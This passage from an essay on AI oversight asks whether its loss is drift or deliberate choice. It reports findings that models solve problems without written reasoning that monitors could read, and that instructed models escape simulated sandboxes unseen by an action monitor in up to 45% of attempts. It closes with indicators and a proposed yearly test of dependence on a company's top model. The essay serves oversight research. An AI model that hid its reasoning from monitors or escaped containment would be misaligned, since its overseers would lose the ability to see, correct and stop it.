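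The evidence on monitoring points more clearly towards drift. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers now often monitor one AI model by having another read its actions and written reasoning.

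In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of this kind of oversight to erode without effective intervention. They based their assessment partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

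*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says that without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could only solve six-minute problems this way. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect steps the model doesn't write down.

In another test, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there.

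The researchers told the model to escape and used a version without its usual safeguards, so these results don't show that models are escaping from their developers. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The trend resembles drift because nobody set out to make AI harder to monitor. It seems to be largely a side effect of making models more capable. But the change from six minutes to 40 came with particular models, and a company decides whether to use each one. It could turn part of this drift into a decision by setting a limit in advance on how much a model may do without visible reasoning, and keeping any model that exceeds the limit away from sensitive work.

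Several observations over the next few years would help to show which view is closer to the truth:

| What to observe | Would favour the decision view | Would favour the drift view |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of serious incidents | One choice would have prevented most of the harm | Many small approvals contributed, and few people remember making them |
| The share of AI work that people check | Sudden falls after recorded decisions | A steady fall that nobody approved |
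| Companies that make different choices after similar warnings | Their levels of oversight stay far apart | Competition brings them back to similar levels |
| Attempts to stop using a model | People can still stop it until one identifiable handover | Stopping becomes a little harder every year |

Comparing companies would be especially useful because it could show whether a cautious choice lasts. If one company kept its models' reasoning readable and its rivals didn't, researchers could check two years later whether it still had better oversight or had given way, as Elaris does in the competing-AIs variant.

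A company could also test its dependence on its most capable model by working without it for one week each year and recording what it could no longer do. OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models for eleven days in autumn 2026, so the exercise is still possible. If the exercise stopped more of the company's work each year, people would be losing the ability to stop relying on the model, even if it had never misbehaved.
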